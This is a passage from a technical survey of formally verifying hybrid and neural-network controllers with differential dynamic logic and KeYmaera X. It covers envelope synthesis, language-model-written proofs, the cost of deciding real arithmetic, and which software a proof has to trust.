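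CESAR can increase the number of switches it allows, and it stops when another switch adds no new states. Some systems, such as a car that has to keep moving around a circular track, need endless switching, and CESAR's fallback strategies do not cover them. To show that an envelope is the largest possible, one proves that the environment wins from every state outside it. This is easy for the train, because accelerating never helps a train that cannot stop in time.

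CESAR produced envelopes for all eight systems in its test set, taking 14 to 49 seconds each, and KeYmaera X proved all of them safe. Six were optimal. The other two were for a parachutist and a robot that steers along curves, whose differential equations don't have convenient solutions. For such equations CESAR uses invariants from Pegasus instead, which can make the envelope smaller than necessary.

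### Envelopes for arbitrary games

CESAR's sketch must consist of one choice among listed actions, followed by one plant. In their 2025 work on hybrid games, Kabra and colleagues removed this restriction with *subvalue maps*. A subvalue map gives every point in a game a condition that is sufficient for the controller to still win from there. The controller may make any move that leads to a point whose condition holds.

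In their introductory example, Angel is the controller and must keep x above 0. In each round, Angel either adds a number a to the speed v as many times as desired, or subtracts 1 from v and picks a new a. Demon then lets x change at rate v for any length of time. Working backwards from the goal gives these conditions:

| Point in the game | Angel can still win if |
|---|---|
| before x starts to change | x > 0 and v ≥ 0 |
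| before subtracting 1 | x > 0 and v ≥ 1 |
| before adding a | x > 0, and v ≥ 0 or a > 0 |
| at the start of a round | x > 0, and v ≥ 0 or a > 0 |

With x = 1, v = −3 and a = 2, Angel has to choose addition and add at least twice. With v = 1.5, Angel may choose either option. A map is *inductive* if its conditions also ensure that Angel always has a permitted move. A fallback action meets the same requirement in a runtime monitor. Kabra and colleagues proved that every game has a most permissive inductive map, although computing it may be impossible in practice. The same method handles both goals the controller must reach and dangers it must avoid.

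Loops and difficult differential equations remain the obstacle, because working backwards through them requires an invariant. Finding one still takes expert insight, and a language model can help.

### The predator–prey proof

In the 2026 study described earlier, in which GPT-5 wrote proofs for KeYmaera X, Kabra and colleagues explain one case in detail. With c in place of one of their letters, the numbers of prey x and predators y follow

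> x′ = ax − bxy,  y′ = cxy − gy

Both rates are zero when x = g/c and y = a/b. With a = 0.6, b = 0.02, c = 0.005 and g = 0.5, this equilibrium is 100 prey and 30 predators. Suppose the forest department must keep at least 60 prey and 20 predators, and currently has 80 and 25. The winning strategy is to add 20 prey and 5 predators, which brings both populations to the equilibrium.

GPT-5's loop invariant consists of

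> x_min ≤ x ≤ g/c,  y_min ≤ y ≤ a/b

together with the assumptions that the equilibrium lies above both minimums and that all four constants are positive. The upper limits are essential, since the department can add animals but cannot remove them. They ensure that g/c − x and a/b − y are never negative, so the department can always add exactly that many. The populations then sit at the equilibrium, which satisfies the invariant again.

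The proof also has to show that the populations stay at the equilibrium. The ordinary differential invariant rule fails because x′ is zero only at special points, and the proof may not assume that the system is at one. The *differential radical invariant* rule was made for equations like these. It lists the expressions that should stay zero, then their first derivatives, second derivatives and so on, until the new derivatives are combinations of expressions already on the list. If everything on the list is zero at the start, it stays zero. Here the first derivatives already qualify:

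> x′ = −bx(y − a/b),  y′ = cy(x − g/c)

Each is a multiple of an expression that is zero at the equilibrium, so the list ends there.

The script also introduces the statement 1 = 1 in several places to work around a bug that stopped KeYmaera X from applying a valid rule.

### What the proofs cost

Kabra and colleagues ran two sets of four attempts on each case. A set ended when one attempt succeeded or the four had spent $12 in total. They then removed some of the initial assumptions from each problem, described the desired strategy in plain English, and asked for a complete subvalue map. For this task, GPT-5 guessed the difficult entries, symbolic computation filled in the easy ones, and provers checked the guesses. Each case had four attempts and a total budget of $10.

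| Case | Proof, first set | Proof, second set | Subvalue map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear coolant | $6.90 | $5.80 | $10.00, not solved |
| Train with air brakes | $7.00 | $5.20 | $5.50 |
| Predators and prey | $12.00, not solved | $3.60 | $2.80 |
| Chemical reaction | $2.00 | $3.70 | $0.70 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | $3.30 | $5.50 | $0.70 |

Nine of the ten sets of proof attempts succeeded, so the result of five out of five doesn't depend on one lucky run. The earlier tool for subvalue maps, which doesn't use a language model, solved none of the five synthesis problems, though Kabra and colleagues think it could succeed with heuristics written for each case. GPT-5 solved four, but only two when it could neither use the full proof system for difficult checks nor choose which earlier guess to revise.

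Newer models have written proofs far longer than the 49-line script, though in other fields. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines in the proof language Lean. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Those proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026). GPT-5's failures are therefore weak evidence of what current models could do with hybrid systems.

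The proofs can be this long without anyone reading them because, as Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*, a small checker rejects every invalid one.

### The model still has to be right

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the software proofs all concern the same kind of property, that a program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, in one modelled computing environment. People could therefore write the specification once and use it for all 239 entry points. Control systems lack this advantage, because a car, an airship and a coolant system each need their own differential equations, limits and safety condition.

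Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and models. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* supports this, reporting that most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which people had to review over dozens of rounds. Reviewing them was still much easier than checking the original mathematical arguments by hand. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

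The forest example shows how a correct proof can depend on a fragile model. If the department miscounts and the forest holds 110 prey and 30 predators, the model predicts the populations will cycle, with roughly 91 to 110 prey and 27 to 33 predators. Both stay well above their minimums, but 110 prey exceeds the invariant's upper limit, so the proof no longer applies. A proof that tolerates such errors could use the conserved quantity cx − g ln x + by − a ln y. Pegasus would not find it, because Pegasus generates only polynomial invariants and this quantity contains logarithms.

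Automatic synthesis prevents some modelling mistakes. Platzer's survey misprints the test for accelerating, with x − m in place of m − x. CESAR could not have produced this error, because it derives the tests from the plant and the safety condition. Other mistakes remain possible but become easier to notice. If an engineer writes the speed limit into the plant's evolution domain, as in the cruise-control example, a synthesis tool will output "true" as the test for full acceleration, meaning that it is always allowed. Seeing that test gives the engineer good reason to check the model again.

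A wrong braking rate produces no such warning, because the resulting envelope has the right form and only its numbers are off. Finding that error requires measuring the brakes. Time saved on proofs could go into those measurements, and into proving diamond formulas to check that the envelope isn't too strict for the system to do its job.

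## The cost of deciding real arithmetic

Searching for invariants, filling in an envelope's tests and proving safety all lead to the same kind of question. The axioms of dL remove a program statement by statement, and once the program is gone, a formula about real numbers remains. For a car that braked at rate B from distance d and speed v, the formula is

> for all t ≥ 0:  d − vt + Bt²/2 ≥ 0

KeYmaera X passes such formulas to an arithmetic solver, and its answer becomes part of the proof.

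Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can always find the answer. Every formula built from polynomials, comparisons, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers over the real numbers has an equivalent formula without quantifiers, and the algorithm computes it. Platzer, Quesel and Rümmer (2009), in *Real World Verification*, give an example familiar from school. "There is an x with ax² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to

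> (a ≠ 0 ∧ b² − 4ac ≥ 0) ∨ (a = 0 ∧ (b ≠ 0 ∨ c = 0))

Tarski's algorithm is too slow to be practical because its running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The fastest known general method is *cylindrical algebraic decomposition* (CAD), according to *Verified Quadratic Virtual Substitution for Real Arithmetic* (Scharager, Cordwell and colleagues, 2021).

### Dividing the plane into cells

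CAD divides the space of all variables into finitely many cells so that no polynomial in the formula changes sign inside a cell. Testing one point per cell is therefore enough.

Take the braking formula with d = 40 metres and B = 5 m/s². Two variables remain, v and t, and the question is for which speeds v ≥ 0

> 2.5t² − vt + 40 ≥ 0  for all t ≥ 0

The *projection* step eliminates t by finding the speeds at which the pattern of roots along the t-axis changes. Two roots can merge or vanish where the discriminant, v² − 400, is zero. The pattern could also change if a root crossed t = 0 or the leading coefficient vanished, but at every speed the polynomial is 40 at t = 0 and its leading coefficient is 2.5. The only critical speed is therefore 20 m/s.

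The *lifting* step picks a test speed from each range, substitutes it into the polynomial and finds the roots in t. These roots divide the t-axis into cells.

| Speeds | Test speed | Roots with t ≥ 0 | Cells with t ≥ 0 | Formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | 0 | none | 2 | yes |
| 0 < v < 20 | 10 | none | 2 | yes |
| v = 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| v > 20 | 30 | 1.53 and 10.47 | 6 | no |

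At 30 m/s and t = 5, for example, the polynomial is −47.5. The root at 10.47 has no physical meaning, because under the formula the car rolls backwards after it stops at 6 seconds. Checking 14 points therefore gives the answer, v ≤ 20, for infinitely many speeds and times. If d stays a variable, the discriminant becomes v² − 10d and the same procedure returns v² ≤ 10d.

### Doubly exponential growth

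Each projection needs a discriminant for every polynomial and a *resultant* for every pair. The resultant is zero where the two polynomials share a root. Ten polynomials in four variables can thus become 55 in three variables, 1,540 in two and 1,186,570 in one. The degree can square with each projection, so polynomials of degree 2 may lead to polynomials of degree 256 after three projections. For a fixed number of variables, the running time grows like a power of the number of polynomials and of their degree. The exponent grows exponentially with the number of variables, so adding variables increases the running time much more.

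In 1988, James Davenport and Joos Heintz proved that no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential growth in general, because the answer itself can be that long. A simple construction shows how. Let F₀(x, y) be the formula y = 2x² − 1, and define

> Fₖ₊₁(x, y)  ≡  ∃z ∀a ∀b ( ((a = x ∧ b = z) ∨ (a = z ∧ b = y)) → Fₖ(a, b) )

Fₖ₊₁(x, y) is true if Fₖ(x, z) and Fₖ(z, y) are both true for some midpoint z. Each level doubles the number of times the function is applied but adds only one line to the formula. F₅ stands for 32 applications, and F₅(x, 0) is true for exactly 2³² values of x, about 4.3 billion. An equivalent formula without quantifiers needs polynomials with roots at all of these points, so their degrees must add up to at least 2³².

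The construction relies on alternating "there exists" and "for all". The car's formulas contain only "for all", so this lower bound doesn't apply to them, but CAD is still doubly exponential in the number of variables. If we ignore constants, 2^(2^V) is 256 for three variables, 65,536 for four and about 18 quintillion for six, which is how many variables the car has when A, B and T are symbols.

### Asking smaller questions

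A person can often simplify the arithmetic before calling the solver. The proof for the permissive envelope needed

> 2(A − a)(v + (A + B)(T − t)) ≥ 0

which has six variables. But this is a product of two factors, so we can call them p and q and ask only whether p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 imply pq ≥ 0. That has two variables. Showing that q ≥ 0 takes another small question, with three variables standing for v, A + B and T − t. Replacing expressions in this way is always sound, because a fact about all p and q includes the ones we need. It can go too far, though. If the fact depends on how p and q are related, the simplified formula is false and the solver will reject it.

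An automatic prover has to decide which branch of the proof to work on, when to call the solver and which formulas to pass to it. Platzer (2007), in *Combining Deduction and Algebraic Constraints for Hybrid System Analysis*, analysed these decisions in proofs about train control and reports that they considerably affect whether a proof is feasible in practice.

### Virtual substitution for low degrees

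*Virtual substitution* avoids CAD when the variable to be eliminated appears at most squared. For the car with B = 5, suppose we ask whether a collision is possible:

> there is a t with t ≥ 0 and 2.5t² − vt + d < 0

If any such t exists, there is also one at t = 0 or just after a root of the quadratic. In general the method also tests a point far to the left of all roots, but t ≥ 0 rules that out here. At t = 0, the formula becomes d < 0. The roots are (v ± √(v² − 10d))/5, and the quadratic is negative just after the smaller root if v² > 10d. That root must also be at least 0, which means v ≥ √(v² − 10d).

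The answer can't contain square roots, so the method replaces this last condition with an equivalent one, v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ 0. For a car with v ≥ 0 and d ≥ 0, a collision is therefore possible exactly when v² > 10d. The method is called "virtual" because it rewrites the condition this way and never inserts the root itself.

Removing square roots tends to raise the degree in other variables. In an example from Scharager and colleagues, eliminating x from x² = 2 ∧ xy² + 2y + 1 = 0 leaves a polynomial of degree 4 in y, which this version of the method can't eliminate. The order in which variables are eliminated also matters. In x = 0 ∧ xy³ + y = 0, starting with y fails because y is cubed, but starting with x leaves only y = 0. Solvers such as Redlog therefore combine virtual substitution with CAD.

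### Certificates that are easy to check

Some true inequalities have a proof that fits on one line. For the braking car,

> 2B(d − vt + Bt²/2) = (Bt − v)² + (2Bd − v²)

The square cannot be negative, and the last term is at least 0 when the car has room to stop, so the identity proves the braking formula for every positive B. Finding the identity is harder than checking it, which anyone can do by multiplying out.

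*Positivstellensatz* certificates generalise this idea to any formula whose quantifiers are all "for all". They derive a contradiction from the assumption that the claim is false. Platzer and colleagues illustrate one with the claim that x ≥ y and z ≥ 0 imply xz ≥ yz. This is the step the car proof needed, with x = A, y = a and z for the other factor. If the claim were false, yz − xz would be positive, and some number c would satisfy (yz − xz)c² = 1. The certificate is the identity

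> c²(x − y)z + ((yz − xz)c² − 1) + 1 = 0

Under the assumptions, the first term is at least 0 and the second is 0, so the left-hand side is at least 1, which is impossible.

A program can search for certificates with *semidefinite programming*, a form of numerical optimisation, by fixing a maximum degree and raising it whenever the search fails. A certificate always exists for a true claim, but the known bounds on its degree are at least triply exponential, so in the worst case this is no better than CAD. Hellwig and colleagues also use an unreliable search to find witnesses for zonotope containment, then check them exactly.

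### Fast solvers that sometimes fail

Other solvers give up the guarantee of an answer. *A heuristic prover for real inequalities* (Avigad, Lewis and Roux, 2014) describes Polya, which reasons separately about sums and products and shares the results between the two. It doesn't multiply out polynomials, so large exponents don't slow it down. It can prove that x¹⁵⁰⁰ + y¹⁵⁰⁰ > x¹⁵⁰⁰y¹⁵⁰⁰ when x is positive and y is between 0 and 1, a problem on which the solver Z3 failed.

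The same restriction makes Polya run forever on x² + 2x + 1 ≥ 0, which is (x + 1)² ≥ 0. It would probably also have trouble with the braking formula unless someone wrote out the square first.

Polya did far better on actual proof obligations than these failures suggest. Avigad and colleagues gave it 4,442 problems generated by KeYmaera, with a limit of three seconds each. It solved 4,252 (96%) in about six minutes total. When allowed to split problems into cases, it solved 15 more and took about ten minutes total.

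### Measured performance

Platzer and colleagues (2009) compared four implementations of quantifier elimination against certificate searches and against *Gröbner bases*, a method for reasoning about polynomial equations. Gröbner bases alone cannot show that x² = −1 has no real solution, because the equation has complex solutions. A new combination of Gröbner bases with a search for sums of squares solves this case, and it outperformed the individual methods on some of the problems.

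Scharager and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 with 378 problems, mostly derived from the 2009 set, and a 30-second limit on each. Wolfram Engine solved every problem from the 2009 set, closely followed by Redlog and Z3. Virtual substitution without CAD solved 322 problems in Wolfram Engine and 304 in a new implementation with a correctness proof. SMT-RAT solved 191 in its quantifier elimination mode. Some solvers also gave contradictory answers, which makes their results harder to trust.

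These results show that typical problems from hybrid systems are much easier than the worst case. They are weaker evidence that whole proofs are easy, because a proof requires the solver to settle every formula in it. If a solver succeeds on 96% of formulas and failures are independent, it completes only 13% of proofs that need 50 formulas. The benchmarks also over-represent problems that somebody had already reduced to a reasonable size.

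### Staying within linear arithmetic

Qian and Platzer's earlier theorem reduces many safety questions about linear differential equations to linear arithmetic, which has no products of variables and for which existing solvers can produce checkable proofs. The theorem covers equations of the form x′ = Ax up to a time limit T, where x is a list of variables and A is a matrix of rational numbers. The starting set must be *compact* (bounded, with its boundary included), the condition to prove must be *open* (with its boundary excluded), and linear formulas must describe both.

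Braking has this form if the braking rate b is a variable that never changes: d′ = −v, v′ = −b, b′ = 0. Suppose b = 5 and the car starts between 41 and 42 metres away at 19 to 20 m/s. The claim that d > 0 for four seconds is then true with at least a metre to spare. The proof that such claims are always provable has several steps.

dL tests whether a linear inequality is an invariant by using successive derivatives of its expression. For d, these are −v, b and 0, all linear. In general, each derivative multiplies by the n × n matrix A once more. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, Aⁿ is a linear combination of lower powers of A, so no atomic inequality needs more than n derivatives.

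A program builds a piecewise linear approximation of the motion. It computes approximate values at the points of a grid of starting states and times, then joins these values with flat pieces. If the grid is fine enough, the approximation's values and slopes are as close as desired to those of the true motion.

The proof encloses the true motion in a band around the approximation. Two ghost variables, g and w, control the band's width. They satisfy g′ = Lg and w′ = Lw + g, where L is at least the largest row sum of absolute values in A. If the approximation and its slope are accurate to within h, the band h(2g + w − 1) grows at least as fast as the true motion can drift from the approximation. All these expressions are linear.

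The ghosts grow exponentially, and linear arithmetic has no exponential function, so the proof bounds g from above by a chain of line segments, each with a slope of at least L times its value. With L = 1, ten segments give an upper bound of 2.868 on e ≈ 2.718, and a hundred give 2.732.

Because the starting set is compact and the condition is open, if the claim is true, there is a gap between the reachable states and the boundary of the safe region. The error band of a sufficiently accurate approximation fits entirely within this gap, and linear arithmetic can check this. A similar argument applies to diamond formulas about reaching an open target.

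The openness condition excludes an important case. A car that starts 40 metres away at 20 m/s stops exactly at the obstacle, so d ≥ 0 holds with no margin and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also covers only continuous motion. A control loop still needs an invariant, and the car's invariant, v² ≤ 2Bd, isn't linear.

Even where the construction applies, it takes a lot of computation. The proved error bound is h((2 + T)e^(LT) − 1). For four seconds of braking, with L = 1, this is 327 times h, so a one-metre margin requires an approximation accurate to about 3 millimetres. For 20 seconds, the factor is about 11 billion. The number of grid cells also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Qian and Platzer consider it undesirable to use the theorem directly, and leave the computational complexity of certification as an open question.

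A second method, intended for practical use, divides time into short steps of length δ. It approximates the motion over one step by a matrix and applies that matrix repeatedly, adding a proved error bound each time. Halving δ cuts the total error to roughly a quarter. The method needs nonlinear reasoning only for the bounds on a single step, and interval calculations are enough for those. In one example from the reachability literature, KeYmaera X certified the motion over two units of time with an error of about 0.004.

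The same approach can certify the output of an untrusted tool. JuliaReach computed 100 zonotopes for a system with five variables. After these were enlarged by about 0.00001 to allow for rounding, KeYmaera X proved that they contain the system's true motion.

### The same cost in neural networks

Whether a network stays within an envelope is also a question about real arithmetic. In a direct encoding, every ReLU unit adds a variable, so a general solver must handle 258 variables for the larger cruise-control network of Teuber and colleagues. Z3 returned "unknown" after 510 seconds for the original network and after 1,793 seconds for the retrained one.

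N³V avoids this heavy computation because its exact check has only the network's two inputs as variables. In N³V's 87-second run on the original network, the exact check dismissed 1,889 regions as false alarms. When N³V ran without linear approximations of the curved conditions, 5,658 false alarms reached the exact check and the run took 228 seconds.

Even with few inputs, the exact check was one of the two bottlenecks in the airship study. The method also depends on the network receiving only a few numbers, such as distance and speed. With a camera image of even 28 by 28 pixels as input, the exact check would have 784 variables, far too many for CAD.

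## Which software a proof has to trust

If an arithmetic solver wrongly reports a formula as true, KeYmaera X can end up with a "proof" of a false theorem. A mistake in KeYmaera X itself, in a network verifier or in a reachability tool can do the same damage. How much software has to be correct depends on the guarantee:

| Guarantee | Software that has to be correct |
|---|---|
| Reachable sets of plant and network | the whole reachability tool, including its network bounds and its rounding |
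| Proved envelope with a runtime monitor | the prover's kernel, the arithmetic solver, and the code of the monitor and fallback |
| Proved envelope with a network checked beforehand | the kernel, the arithmetic solver, the network verifier, the argument that joins their results, and the code that runs the network |

The *trusted kernel* is the part of a theorem prover whose correctness every proof depends on. With a monitor, the proof does not require the network or any analysis of it to be correct. VeriPhy extends the proof down to the monitor's machine code.

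### A rule that is easy to get wrong

Proof rules are short on paper but easy to program incorrectly. Suppose a car drives towards an obstacle at a constant 20 m/s, its distance d from the obstacle is 50 metres at the start, and each round of the loop lasts up to half a second. The condition d ≥ 40 holds at the start. If the proof could still assume d = 50 when it checks a round, d ≥ 40 would also hold afterwards, because the car covers at most 10 metres per round. The loop rule would then accept a proof that the car never comes closer than 40 metres. That proof is wrong because d = 50 is true only before the first round.

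Mitsch and Platzer (2020) describe a safeguard in KeYmaera's loop rule in *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family*. The prover's general mechanism for applying rules kept extra assumptions automatically, which is harmless for most rules but wrong for the loop rule. The safeguard against this took 788 lines of Java, and the rule for differential invariants relied on another 2,413 lines of Java and Scala. An error in any of these lines could have made a false theorem provable.

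### Uniform substitution

KeYmaera X avoids most of this code by storing each axiom as one concrete formula. The axiom for choices, for example, is

> [a ∪ b] P ↔ [a] P ∧ [b] P

Here a, b and P are symbols of the logic itself, and the formula is true whatever programs and condition they stand for. To use the axiom, a proof replaces the symbols with actual programs and formulas. A single operation, *uniform substitution*, does this for every axiom. Alonzo Church introduced it for first-order logic, and Platzer (2016) extended it to hybrid programs in *A Complete Uniform Substitution Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*.

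The assignment axiom shows what can go wrong. For the variable d, it is

> [d := f] p(d) ↔ p(f)

Suppose we replace f with 50 and p(·) with (· ≥ 40), where the dot marks the place for the argument. The result is correct:

> [d := 50] d ≥ 40 ↔ 50 ≥ 40

Now suppose we replace p(·) with (d ≥ 40), which ignores the argument:

> [d := 50] d ≥ 40 ↔ d ≥ 40

The left side is always true, because d has just become 50. The right side is about the old value of d, so it is false for a car 10 metres from the obstacle. With this formula, anyone could prove that every car is at least 40 metres from its obstacle.

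The kernel must reject the second substitution because it *captures* a variable. The replacement for p contains d, and the axiom puts it after a program that changes d, so d would stand for two different values. Before substituting, the kernel computes which variables each replacement depends on and which variables the surrounding program may change. It rejects the substitution if the two sets overlap.

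The same check prevents unsound instances of the other axioms. For the vacuous axiom, p → [a] p, the kernel accepts v ≥ 0 → [t := 0] v ≥ 0 as an instance and rejects t = 1 → [t := 0] t = 1.

When the kernel computes which variables a formula depends on, it may ignore a variable's old value only if the program assigns to that variable on every path. For example, the truth of [x := 1 ∪ y := 2] x ≥ 1 depends on the old value of x, because the program may take the second branch and leave x unchanged.

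### The size of the kernel

The kernel of KeYmaera X is usually reported as 1,700 lines. That figure comes from the 2015 paper that introduced the prover, *KeYmaera X* by Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, and excludes another 1,700 lines for reading and printing formulas. The project site now lists 2,000 lines. Mitsch and Platzer also counted 2,000 in 2020, or 7,000 with the parser and the interface to arithmetic solvers. *Formally verified differential dynamic logic*, by Bohrer, Rahli and colleagues (2017), is the source of the figure for SpaceEx and also gives line counts for the cores of the general-purpose proof assistants Isabelle and Coq.

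| Program | Trusted lines of code |
|---|---|
| KeYmaera | 136,000 of 182,000 |
| KeYmaera X, core only | 2,000 |
| KeYmaera X, with parser and solver interface | 7,000 of 64,000 |
| SpaceEx | about 100,000 |
| Isabelle, core | 8,913 |
| Coq, kernel | 16,538 |

The figure of 1,700 lines of code was accurate for KeYmaera X's core in 2015, but 7,000 is better to compare with KeYmaera's 136,000, because those two counts both include the parser and the solver interface. The comparison with SpaceEx is rougher. KeYmaera X sends its hard arithmetic to an outside program, usually Mathematica, which none of these counts include.

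### Tactics and generators

KeYmaera X has about 400 *tactics*, programs that choose and combine proof steps so that users don't have to write long proofs one axiom at a time. Fulton and colleagues designed the kernel so that only it can create the objects that represent proved facts. Tactics can read these objects but not alter them. A faulty tactic therefore cannot prove anything false, and neither can a wrong guess from Pegasus or a language model.

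For example, the tactic for assignments first tries to substitute the new value directly through the kernel. If the kernel rejects the substitution because it would capture a variable, the tactic uses a different axiom, which records the new value as an equation. Earlier versions analysed the formula to predict whether the kernel would accept the substitution, but Mitsch and Platzer report that this was too error-prone.

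KeYmaera relied on Mathematica or a Java library to solve differential equations correctly. KeYmaera X instead proves each solution with a tactic of about 1,500 lines. The tactic needs only one axiom about variables that change at a constant rate.

The design makes proving slower. Mitsch and Platzer found that KeYmaera X's tactics were less efficient than KeYmaera's built-in search, although KeYmaera could take an hour for a single step of a large proof.

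### Machine-checked proofs about the logic

A small kernel is easier to inspect, but its axioms could still be wrong. Bohrer and colleagues therefore defined the meaning of dL in both Isabelle and Coq, and proved in each that the axioms are valid and that uniform substitution is sound. They used two systems so that a mistake missed in one could still be caught in the other.

They found one bug in KeYmaera X that could have led to a false theorem. It concerned renaming a variable in an assignment. In KeYmaera X, x′ is a variable of its own, which holds the rate of change of x. The formula

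> [x := x′] x = x′

is always true. Renaming x to y, but leaving the right-hand side of the assignment alone, gives

> [y := x′] y = y′

This compares the rate of x with the rate of y, which can differ. The kernel should have rejected the renaming because x′ also appears after the assignment, but it didn't check for that. No existing code in KeYmaera X depended on the bug, and the developers fixed it. Renaming was also the only part of the kernel without a proof on paper, which suggests that such proofs had helped prevent bugs in the other parts.

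The formalizations have some important gaps:

- They have no support for real arithmetic. Users have to leave arithmetic facts unproved or prove them separately in Isabelle or Coq.
- Their axiom for differential ghosts covers only a single equation, while the car has three. The Coq version proves only that a ghost may be added to a fact already known. Ghost proofs need the opposite direction, which removes the ghost at the end, and this requires a theorem on the existence of solutions that Coq's analysis library lacked.
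- They produced proof checkers that run inside Isabelle and Coq. The Scala code of KeYmaera X itself remains unverified.

A third proof assistant, PVS, also has an embedding of dL. Qian and Platzer list all three as possible checkers for dL proofs. Platzer's survey cites PVS work on an extension of dL that can also express properties of the intermediate states of a run. Such an embedding is only as reliable as the proof assistant that hosts it.

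### What remains trusted

The arithmetic solver is the largest gap in an ordinary dL proof. Most procedures for real arithmetic return an answer without a proof, so Qian and Platzer describe dL proofs as machine-checkable only up to arithmetic. The KeYmaera X installation page recommends Mathematica, whose source code is not public, for the best functionality. Solvers can be wrong, since some contradicted each other in the 2021 comparison described earlier. KeYmaera X stores each arithmetic fact as a separate lemma, so a user can check the same lemmas with a second solver. Certificates such as sums of squares would be better, because the kernel could check them.

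A network verifier raises a similar problem. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the guarantee depends on the verifier's report that no counterexample exists, which can't be checked that way. Rounding alone can make that report wrong. For example, if the constant in the small network that, at a speed of 20 m/s, accelerates from exactly 42.814 metres is changed from 0.014 to 0.013999, the network accelerates one micrometre too close to the obstacle. Near 42.814 metres, single-precision numbers are about four micrometres apart, so a verifier that uses them could miss the violation. A micrometre is harmless to a car, but the theorem would be false, and rounding errors can grow from layer to layer in a deep network.

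The last item is the step that joins the two results. VerSAILLE justifies this step with a theorem on paper, and no program checks that the results fit together. If someone gave N³V a slightly different invariant, or swapped the network's two inputs, KeYmaera X and N³V could both report success and the car could still crash. In the antibiotic proof, Rocq (formerly Coq) accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so the assumption is explicit but still unchecked.

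### Making the join a proof step

*Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2026) introduces a logic in which one formula can describe a system whose parts are in different programming languages. Its example is a car approaching a stop sign. The car's controller is a Java method, with Java's integer overflows, and a hybrid program describes the car's motion. The prover KeY can reason about the method and KeYmaera X about the motion, but neither can handle both.

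The framework asks for the same few things from each language: its variables, its basic formulas and its programs, with rules for reasoning about them. It can then *combine* two languages, so that one program may contain pieces of both, and *lift* the result by adding choices, sequences and loops. The safety claim for the car has the familiar form

> init → [(ctrl; transfer; plant)*] safe

but ctrl is now Java, plant is a hybrid program, and transfer passes the chosen acceleration from one to the other. Let J be the invariant and E the condition that the acceleration lies in the envelope. The rules for loops and sequences reduce the claim to

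```
J      →  [ctrl; transfer] (J ∧ E)
J ∧ E  →  [plant] J
```

together with the usual conditions that init implies J and J implies safety. The work on the first formula falls mainly to KeY, and KeYmaera X can prove the second. Both formulas come from the same claim, so they cannot disagree about J or E. Teuber and colleagues proved all the rules sound in Isabelle. They also point out that the usual alternative, in which each part has its own contract, needs an argument outside any program logic to put the contracts together.

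The framework can use languages other than Java. For a neural controller, someone would define a language whose programs are networks and replace ctrl with the network. The first formula would then be exactly the property that N³V checks. This would remove the gap between the results, but the proof would still be no more reliable than N³V's answer.

### Verified reachability and checked output

Reachability tools can account for rounding errors by using *validated* interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three decimals, a third becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and adding three of these gives 0.999 to 1.002, which contains the true value of 1. Ordinary rounding gives 0.999. But the computed interval can still be wrong if the tool has a programming error.

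The algorithm itself can also be verified. Bohrer and colleagues describe how Fabian Immler did this in Isabelle for a set-based analysis of differential equations. They consider the result more trustworthy than SpaceEx but less automated, and less expressive and scalable than dL. They work on dL themselves, so they aren't neutral, but Immler's work does show that computing with sets doesn't require trusting a large tool. Hellwig and colleagues think it would take a prohibitive amount of work to prove that the highly tuned numerical code in today's fastest tools is correct.

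An easier option is to leave the tool as it is and check its output. Qian and Platzer compare this to how SAT solvers, which search for solutions to logical puzzles, are checked. These solvers are complicated and mostly unverified, but when they find that a puzzle has no solution, they also produce a proof that a small verified program can check. It had been unclear what such a proof should look like for differential equations, and dL supplies a format. Qian and Platzer also give a procedure with which KeYmaera X can certify reachable sets that an untrusted tool has computed for linear equations. A certified result doesn't depend on trusting the reachability tool, so the contrast between 100,000 lines and 7,000 matters only for uncertified results.

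### A fully checked proof for a neural controller

The same idea could remove the network verifier from the list of trusted software. For speeds between 10 and 20 m/s, the small safe network accelerates exactly when d ≥ 3.14v − 19.986. A violation would also need 10d < v² + 1.4v + 0.14. One identity rules this out for the whole range:

> 10(d − 3.14v + 19.986) + (v² + 1.4v + 0.14 − 10d) = (v − 10)(v − 20)

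In a violation, the first term on the left would be at least 0 and the second would be positive, but the right side is never positive between 10 and 20 m/s, so no violation can occur in that range. A checker only has to multiply out both sides in exact fractions and confirm that one ReLU unit is on and the other off throughout the range.

A verifier would have to produce a certificate like this for every region of the network's inputs, along with evidence that the regions cover the whole invariant. The proof of the envelope would need certificates for its own arithmetic, and a logic like that of Teuber and colleagues would have to combine this proof with the one about the network. The user would then trust a kernel, a certificate checker and the definitions of the car, the network and safety. The certificates for a network with hundreds of units could be very large, but programs would produce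 and check them, so people would have to read only the definitions.

Such a proof would still be about a network that computes with exact real numbers. The car's computer rounds, so the proof would also have to bound the difference between the exact and rounded results.

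## Sampling, delay, sensor error and rounding

A car's computer differs from the controller in a proof in several ways. It rounds numbers, checks its sensors only at intervals, gets slightly wrong readings, and has to wait for the brakes to respond. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues) names uncertain timing and imperfect perception as practical limits on the components of autonomous systems. A proof covers such imperfections only if the model includes them, and most of them require the car to keep a longer distance.

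### Events and clocks

The car has had a time-triggered controller so far. An event-triggered one has a simpler test, because it can accelerate right up to the last safe braking point:

```
ctrl   ≡  (?(d > v²/(2B)); a := A)  ∪  (a := −B)
plant  ≡  {d′ = −v, v′ = a  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ d ≥ v²/(2B)}
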